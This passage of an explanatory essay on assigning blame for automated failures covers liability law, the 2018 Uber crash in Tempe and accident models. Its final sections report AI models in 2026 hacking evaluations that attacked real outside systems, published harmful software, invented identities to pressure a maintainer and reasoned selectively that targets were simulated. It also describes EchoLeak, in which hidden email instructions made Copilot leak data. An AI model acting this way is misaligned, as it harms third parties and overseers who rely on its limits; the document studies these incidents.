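For the harms it does cover, the directive makes attribution less of an obstacle. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. A claimant who can't inspect a model's training data may therefore still win. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them, and the companies can argue afterwards about who caused what.

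A deployer isn't normally a manufacturer, but it can become one by modifying the product. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* says the directive extends liability to "any person who substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control". A shop's ordinary system prompt probably isn't a substantial modification, since the developer expected deployers to write one. Turning a general chatbot into an adviser on drug doses might be, if that creates a danger the developer hadn't planned for. Outside the directive, claims against careless deployers mostly depend on national law, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains.

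The EU's AI Act has a similar rule about duties. It places most obligations for high-risk systems on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk
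- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the lamp shop used its chatbot to choose between job applicants, the change of purpose would probably make the shop a provider, because recruitment is generally high-risk under the act. The original provider would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These duties are meant to make a system safe in advance, and breaking them doesn't by itself determine who pays for an injury. But under the revised directive, a court can presume a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

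American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. This line is hard to draw for a language model, because its design affects the user mainly through what it writes. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law and hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

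### Blaming the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in a 2019 paper that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She called that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given pilots less practice at flying by hand.

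xAI's explanation in May 2025 fits her description fairly well. It put the failure down to an unauthorised change, which makes an employee the culprit, but the company had let one person's edit reach the public. Air Canada tried something different and treated the chatbot itself as the one to blame.

Another view is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, an argument the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A clerk who can stop a wrong payment by reading one line may be the cheapest safeguard, and would then bear the loss. But if the clerk has to approve 200 payments an hour, the shop could prevent more errors by limiting what the chatbot can pay out.

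The cheapest safeguard also depends on how many shops use the model. Suppose a model invents returns policies whenever the prompt contains none. A shop can spend £500 on a program that catches this, or the developer can spend £2 million retraining the model to stop. The program is far cheaper for one shop, but 10,000 shops would spend £5 million in total, so retraining would be cheaper overall. No single shop has a reason to pay for it, though. If the error instead comes from last year's policy being left in the prompt, only the shop can fix it, which takes five minutes.

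| Who bears the loss | What that party has reason to do | What is likely to stay unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk who approves replies | Reject anything doubtful | The clerk's workload and the chatbot's error rate |
| The customer | Check every reply, or stop using the chatbot | The prompt, the permissions and the model |
| The shop | Correct the prompt, limit permissions, change models | The model's disposition, unless many shops leave |
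| The developer | Improve the training and warn deployers | A policy that only the shop can update |

Elish's argument is strongest against making the clerk pay. A shop that can pass its losses to the clerk has a reason to add a human approval step that looks like a safeguard, even if nobody could do the checking properly. Making the shop pay removes that reason, but it can also make the shop responsible for server faults and model behavior it can't fix. The shop would then need a contract that lets it recover those losses from the developer, which a small lamp shop can rarely negotiate.

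## How do accident investigators explain a failure with many causes?

Accident investigators try to stop a failure from happening again, while courts decide who pays for it. In the United States, the law keeps the two jobs apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, doesn't assign fault, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. It does name causes, often several for one accident.

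Investigators have developed different models of how causes combine. The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case for comparing them because the car's computer, its supervisor and her employer all failed, and the car recorded nearly everything.

### The crash in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself along a city street at about 45 mph. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

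The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its classification of her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
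| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady progress across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from the movements of an object it classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

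Uber deliberately suppressed hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second, without any warning, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands.

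The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It switched to one after a new tablet made it easier to log events, and the change let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager.

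The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, which are conditions that helped cause the accident. Uber's were poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The agency attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

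### Following the chain back

In the simplest model, an accident is a chain of events. An investigator starts from the harm and asks why each event happened, working back to a root cause, an early cause whose removal would have prevented everything after it.

In Tempe, the car hit the pedestrian because nobody braked. The system had left the braking to the operator, and she was looking at her phone. If investigators stopped there, they would call the phone the root cause and recommend dismissing the operator and enforcing the ban on phones. The but-for test supports this conclusion because, according to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time.

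The same facts also support a causal chain through the software. The car didn't brake in time because the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. That happened because the system kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. This chain leads to a software repair, which also passes the test. Uber simulated the crash with a later version that kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The death required both the operator's inattention and the software's error, so neither is a better candidate for the root cause.

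Following a single chain can also make a weak repair look strong. Suppose Uber had only removed the one-second pause and let the car brake to lessen an impact. The car had 1.2 seconds, but braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and also raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the same calculation gives 20 to 25 mph.

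### Layers with holes in them

The psychologist James Reason wanted a model of accidents that took account of the whole organisation. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the danger. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up.

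The holes come from two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse who gives the wrong drug. Latent conditions are weaknesses that were already there, sometimes for years, usually because of decisions by designers and managers. They may cause no harm until someone makes a mistake, but an organisation can look for them and repair them first. Reason thinks that nearly all adverse events involve both.

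| Layer in Tempe | Hole | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving software | Discards an object's history and doesn't expect jaywalkers | Latent |
| The Volvo's emergency brakes | Disabled during self-driving | Latent |
| Operator | Looking at her phone | Active |
| Second operator | No longer in the car | Latent |
| Supervisors | Rarely check the recordings | Latent |
| State of Arizona | Requires no safety application if somebody is in the car | Latent |

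Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and on many of those trips several of these holes were already open. Dismissing the operator would have left the latent conditions unchanged. Under the layered model, a better response is to restore the missing defences, and Uber later brought back the second operator and turned the Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on.

There is good evidence that the brakes would have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

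The Swiss cheese model can make the layers look more independent than they are. If three layers fail independently, each in one emergency out of 100, all three will fail together in one emergency out of a million. But if two of them leave every emergency to the third, the whole system fails in one out of 100. In Tempe, Uber's braking rules and its decision to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking both left the emergency to the operator. The layers also affected one another. People become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable, so better driving software could make the operator a worse safeguard.

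### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model that starts from these relationships. She argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the best models go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. She develops the idea at length in her book *Engineering a Safer World*.

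STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A regulator controls a company, managers control operators, and operators control machines. Each controller has to impose constraints, which are limits that keep the system out of dangerous states. It needs feedback to know whether they are working, and an accurate picture of what it controls. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, which is possible even if every component works as designed, as Uber's braking system did in Tempe.

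An investigator using STAMP asks at each level which constraint was missing or weak, and why people's actions made sense to them at the time. On the second question, the safety researcher Dekker (2017) contrasts what he calls the old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with the new view, in which it is a symptom of deeper trouble and the starting point.

| Level | Missing or weak constraint | Why it could have seemed reasonable |
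|---|---|---|
| Designers of the software | The car must brake promptly in an emergency | False alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres, and an operator was there to step in |
| Operator | Watch the road at all times | She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode |
| Managers | Check that operators are watching | Nobody had reported her, she had won a performance award, and the new tablet simplified the work |
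| Arizona | Approve a plan for managing the risks before testing starts | A person in the car could take control |

An action can be reasonable without being excusable. The operator knew about the phone ban, and breaking it was a violation in Reason's sense. But her managers also had reason to doubt that the ban was working. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking it, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber usually checked recordings only after somebody reported a problem, so it probably missed other violations. It treated these cases as individual misconduct, but they were also feedback about a weak constraint.

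A STAMP investigator would therefore recommend better feedback as well as more safeguards. A second operator can also watch the road, but managers still don't know whether either person is watching. Uber's new cameras sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. At the next level up, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a safety plan, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit.

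### Where the search stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described a stop rule, under which people end the search when they find a cause that is familiar enough to count as an explanation and has an available cure.

The rule helps explain why so many investigations end with human error. Carelessness is familiar, retraining or dismissal is always available, and it is hard to trace causes further through a person's mind. The rule also implies that people who can change different things will stop at different causes of the same failure, even if neither has made a factual mistake. If a chatbot promises a refund, the lamp shop's owner will tend to stop at the system prompt, because she can edit it, while an engineer at the developer may trace the failure back to the fine-tuning data.

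An investigator's instructions also affect the findings. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* and argued that every manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors are important. The causes that investigators find reflect those assumptions, and typically become the list of problems to fix. For example, *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) discusses a method that the Swedish nuclear industry had used since the 1990s, in which investigators give equal attention to people, technology and organisation. This makes bad management hard to overlook, but it also makes investigators likely to find some, since few organisations are faultless.

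An accident rarely proves an accident model wrong. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people can explain an accident afterwards to fit the way they already think. The Tempe crash fits the chain-of-events, Swiss cheese and control-structure models, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. It would be fairer to compare whether companies that use one model later have fewer accidents than companies that use another.

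Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable", and that only its exact time and place were unpredictable. Some of this is true even without hindsight. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators encountered them on their routes, so a system that didn't expect jaywalkers was plainly a risk. The decision to use one operator is harder to judge, because a fair judgement would also consider companies that did the same and had no serious crash. As with a suspect prompt, it helps to have the decision judged by experienced people who don't know the outcome.

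Even a well-supported cause may not determine the recommendations. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) contrasts the ideal of fixing whatever the investigation finds with practice, where many other factors influence the remedies. In the Tempe report, the probable cause is the operator's inattention, but all six recommendations go to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. This mismatch is sensible, because Uber had already told operators to put their phones away and telling them again would have achieved little.

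### Bringing the methods to AI

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes an early attempt to add causes to the database, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which was designed to work from published reports alone. An annotator records what the system was for, then how its makers built it, and finally which technical causes may explain the failure, marking each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential", and the average incident had 3.8 technical causes.

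When a report lacks technical detail, annotators consult experts and earlier incidents with similar systems. This is practical, but their expectations may again determine which cause they identify. If earlier entries in the database list skewed training data as the cause of translation errors, annotators are likely to suspect skewed data in the next translation error, even though nobody has examined the data in either case.

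Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that public reports rarely contain enough to identify causes. They mention a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities, which the database attributes to "distributional bias". Internal records might show something more specific, such as bad instructions to the people who rated its answers. The framework they propose draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, and specifies the records an investigator needs:

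| Type of cause | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback, system prompt, faulty software around the model | Documentation, logs of changes, access to the exact version |
| Contextual factors | A vague task, too many permissions, malicious text on a web page | User prompts, everything the agent read, the state and errors of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Missing, misunderstanding or misusing information, or carrying out an action wrongly | Written reasoning, replies and actions |

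System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. Ezell and colleagues apply "cognitive" only to observable flaws in an agent's behavior, so an investigator can use the category without assuming the agent has a mind.

They try the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the failure to filter it was a system factor. But public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden command for a genuine request, or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed it anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might help show which happened.

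Such records can also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to keep nothing for some approved customers. Longer storage would help investigators but would also expose more private conversations. The Tempe investigators, by contrast, had video of the operator, her phone records and sensor data timed to a fraction of a second.

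Researchers still haven't agreed on a common taxonomy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that the AI Incident Database hosts several, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. On the European Commission's form, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave root causes for a final report. On the form from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, they state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. Categories make reports easier to compare, but listing human error as an option will probably lead many reporters to choose it. Open questions avoid this problem, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that the answers may be uninformative without guidance or a follow-up investigation.

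*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection that concentrates on agents, catalogues 487 events. It labels the AI's causal role, the mechanism and the outcome, and the labels allow for missing information. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that this percentage describes their collection, which includes many research demonstrations, and not the risk of using agents. Counts of causes in such a collection need the same caution. The labels may also have to change as evidence comes in, as the diagnosis of the unauthorised attacks in the 2026 cyber evaluations did.

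### If everything is a cause, what should people fix?

The main objection to system models is that they identify so many causes that none stands out as the one to fix. If the software, the operator, her managers and the state all contributed to a death, each of them can blame the others. An engineer can't tell what to change from a phrase like "inadequate safety culture". Naming a root cause may oversimplify the failure, but it at least gives people somewhere to start.

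Defenders of STAMP can reply that it links every missing constraint to somebody who could have imposed it. For example, "Supervisors must watch a sample of recordings every week" gives supervisors a specific task, and anyone can check whether they do it. The *STPA Handbook* also describes a hazard analysis method, based on the same model, that engineers can use to look for missing constraints before an accident.

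This answers the complaint that nobody has to act, but it doesn't show which repair to make first, because a list of missing constraints isn't ranked. To choose, people need to estimate how likely each change is to prevent another accident, how many situations it covers and what it costs. In Tempe, an attentive operator, the Volvo's automatic braking or the later software would each probably have saved the pedestrian. Replacing one inattentive operator would protect only the trips she would have driven, whereas automatic braking protects every trip in every car that has it. A permit system in Arizona would also cover other companies, which in November 2019 could still test there as Uber had.

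The evidence that a repair would have helped usually gets weaker as the repair gets broader. Volvo could simulate the crash with its automatic braking switched on, but nobody can simulate it with a better safety culture at Uber. Broad repairs also take longer. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with Volvo's automatic braking on and two people in each car, but it expected its full safety management system to take four to five years.

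## What caused the unauthorised attacks in the cyber evaluations of 2026?

In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI models had attacked third parties' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic at first mostly blamed a badly configured test environment. Six weeks later, after running experiments on the models involved, it also blamed the models for the same incidents.

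### What happened

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. All three happened in environments run by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

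| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name, and copied and altered its users' data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down, searched for others and broke into an outside system |
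| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to give up, couldn't, and broke into an outside system |

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case, in which AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35. In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do.

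### The July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been misled about internet access, so they had some reason to think that whatever they found was part of the exercise. The exercise instructed them to attack. None of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and the newest had stopped when it realised its target was real.

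This account explained the trigger well. Anthropic still thinks that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test. The misconfiguration was also familiar and easy to repair, and Rasmussen's stop rule predicts that people will stop searching when they reach a cause like that.

It explained the models' disposition less well, and the July report already contained evidence against it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it could see gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic also conceded that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise.

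A false prompt can excuse a model less and less as evidence against the prompt accumulates. Suppose the prompt makes a competent reader 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each sign of the real internet is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, but four independent signs multiply the odds of the real internet by 4⁴ = 256, so the reader should then be about 72% sure that it is real. Actual signs aren't independent, since one very good simulation could produce all of them, so the reader might reasonably need more evidence. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, which gave it many chances to see such signs.

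AISI's disclosure on 4 August was further evidence against the July diagnosis, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's tests even though nobody had left the internet open by mistake. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the July incidents as a failure of operational security together with two problems in the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, makes the full case that the models had these problems. It calls them biased reasoning, which is reading evidence selectively to justify one's actions, and recklessness, which is continuing with a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted relying on what Claude had said to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

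### What the models said, and what was going on inside them

Anthropic first examined the models' written reasoning. During the run, Mythos 5 described its tool outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real 27% of the time. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic then showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise the signs.

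The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias, because some of it comes from a misleading prompt that would affect any reader. The fresh copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. The internal research model, which spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, had a smaller gap. It judged 31% of the evidence from that period to be real, against 66% for fresh copies.

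Researchers can also stop a transcript partway and ask the model a question. Just after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but it almost never did by the time it published the software. Telling it that its answer was a private note raised the rate at which it acknowledged possible harm from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

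These answers show that Mythos 5's statements depended on things other than the evidence, but not which statement, if any, it was acting on. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the real company's system. The next question asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, and Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it was not authorised. But that question strongly hints at the right answer, so the concession is poor evidence that the model already knew it lacked authorisation.

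Anthropic's interpretability tools gave the least certain results. One of them translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. For 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool described the model's internal activity as indicating a real system. Its descriptions can include made-up details, and Karvonen and colleagues found that similar tools didn't help an investigator predict what a model would do. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, because the model was writing out a justification. The company considers these findings inconclusive on their own.

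### Replaying the transcript

Resampling doesn't rely on the model's account of its behaviour, and Shah used it to find the step to blame in a run. Anthropic's researchers edited what the model had just read and compared how often it took the harmful action with and without the edit. This applies the but-for test to one part of the context, as the second step of the Model Incrimination method does.

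In replays, Anthropic added signs that the target system was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

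Opus 4.7 had a different problem. In its reasoning, it plainly identified the company as real but assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers.

| What the researchers added | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Acted outside the test in about 45% of replays | Acted against the company in about 69% |
| Signs that the target was real | About 45% | About 67% |
| A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing | Not reported |
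| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Not reported | About 23% |
| A message restricting what the model could access | Stopped in 90% of replays if the message came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier | 0% |

The rows aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic chose different moments and counted different actions for the two models. For Opus 4.7, the 69% includes replays in which it only read pages, some of them public. It tried to change data, scan the system or get past its access controls in about 21%, and the notice reduced this to 2%.

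Opus 4.7's failure looks like a mistake in Reason's sense. It had a wrong belief about what it was allowed to do, and correcting that belief largely corrected its behaviour. It was also careless, questioning its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Better information changed its statements but not its actions, which counts against a simple mistake. But a flat statement did stop its original plan, so it wasn't indifferent to the truth. The last row suggests a further influence, which Anthropic calls a momentum effect. An instruction that Mythos 5 usually obeyed at once became much less effective after three turns of the model's own activity.

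Resampling also undercut one reassuring point in the July report, that the internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

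Another edit supports blaming the environment. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if something in the environment had broken. When they replayed the run from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in its own incident, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. In both cases, the lack of a working way to end the task seems to have mattered as much as the open internet connection.

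Replaying a decision point with a different model and the same evidence tests the model's contribution. At Mythos 5's decision point, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back. So Mythos 5, like the misconfiguration, was a but-for cause of what happened next, and the failure came from the interaction between the two. But the ranking of models isn't stable, since Opus 5 almost never held back at the internal research model's decision point.

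Resampling also has weaknesses. Invented tool outputs can't perfectly imitate the original environment. A replay that starts midway gives the model a history of bad behaviour to continue, so it can't show how often the model would have started behaving badly. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising, because the mistake in July was to take the written reasoning at face value.

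### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no definitive root cause. It did find milder forms of the reasoning, such as a model noticing a rule and arguing that breaking it was technically allowed. These appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes across five models. The rate didn't increase as training went on, which Anthropic took as a sign that training wasn't directly rewarding this reasoning.

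That inference is reasonable but limited. A steady rate also means that training wasn't removing the habit, and the mild form may have little to do with the severe one. Anthropic also suggests that models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. Counting bad arguments in training would not detect this, because in training the conclusion was usually correct. The habit would do harm only after training, as in goal misgeneralisation.

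A rarer pattern resembles the incidents more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution wasn't available. This pattern also became less common during training.

Anthropic compared its models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than its predecessor Mythos Preview (2.4) and its successor Mythos 5.1 (1.6). But several older models did worse than Mythos 5, averaging up to 5.9. In a separate simulation of an impossible capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and no other Claude model exceeded 39%. Biased reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why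 Mythos 5 took such actions so much more often. Recklessness, or a greater ability to find ways forward, may have mattered more.

The best lead is that Anthropic left some alignment training out of the released version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had made two versions. The first was trained on some early alignment environments in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without them, partly because Anthropic suspected they made the model lazy, and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now says that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

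To test this, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments.

| Version | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The added training helped, but this doesn't prove that its absence caused the attacks, just as the successful repairs didn't establish the cause in the blackmail case. The experiment also used a larger set of environments than the one Anthropic had removed. Comparing the two original versions can't isolate the effect of the alignment environments, because the versions also differed in their penalty for asking questions. That penalty could plausibly have contributed to the model's failure to stop and check.

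Anthropic also hypothesises that training tasks a model can cheat on were partly responsible for the attacks. It deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems more readily than any production model. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can produce this kind of disposition, but it doesn't show that they did so in Mythos 5.

### What AISI found in October

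On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of AISI's incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a form of resampling. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then used a simulator in place of the internet.

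After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Continuing an attack that it could identify as harmful and outside the task resembles the failure to put facts and principles together that Austin described in people.

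This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement always stopped Mythos 5's original plan. Where the information was placed may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while AISI put the clarifications in a long summary of past work. In Anthropic's own test, a reminder quickly lost force. But the two groups used different transcripts, so this is only a likely explanation.

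Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its presence isn't evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Because the arguments all favoured a simulation, the researchers concluded that the model's reasoning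 was probably biased by a motive to complete its task, which they called motivated reasoning.

One-sided errors could also come from a strong expectation of being in a simulation, without any motive. A better test would be a task that the model could finish only if its surroundings were real, to see whether the bias changed direction. The comparison with Opus 4.7 gives some support to the motive explanation, because that model accepted that its target was real but made an error about permission that also let it continue.

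AISI then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

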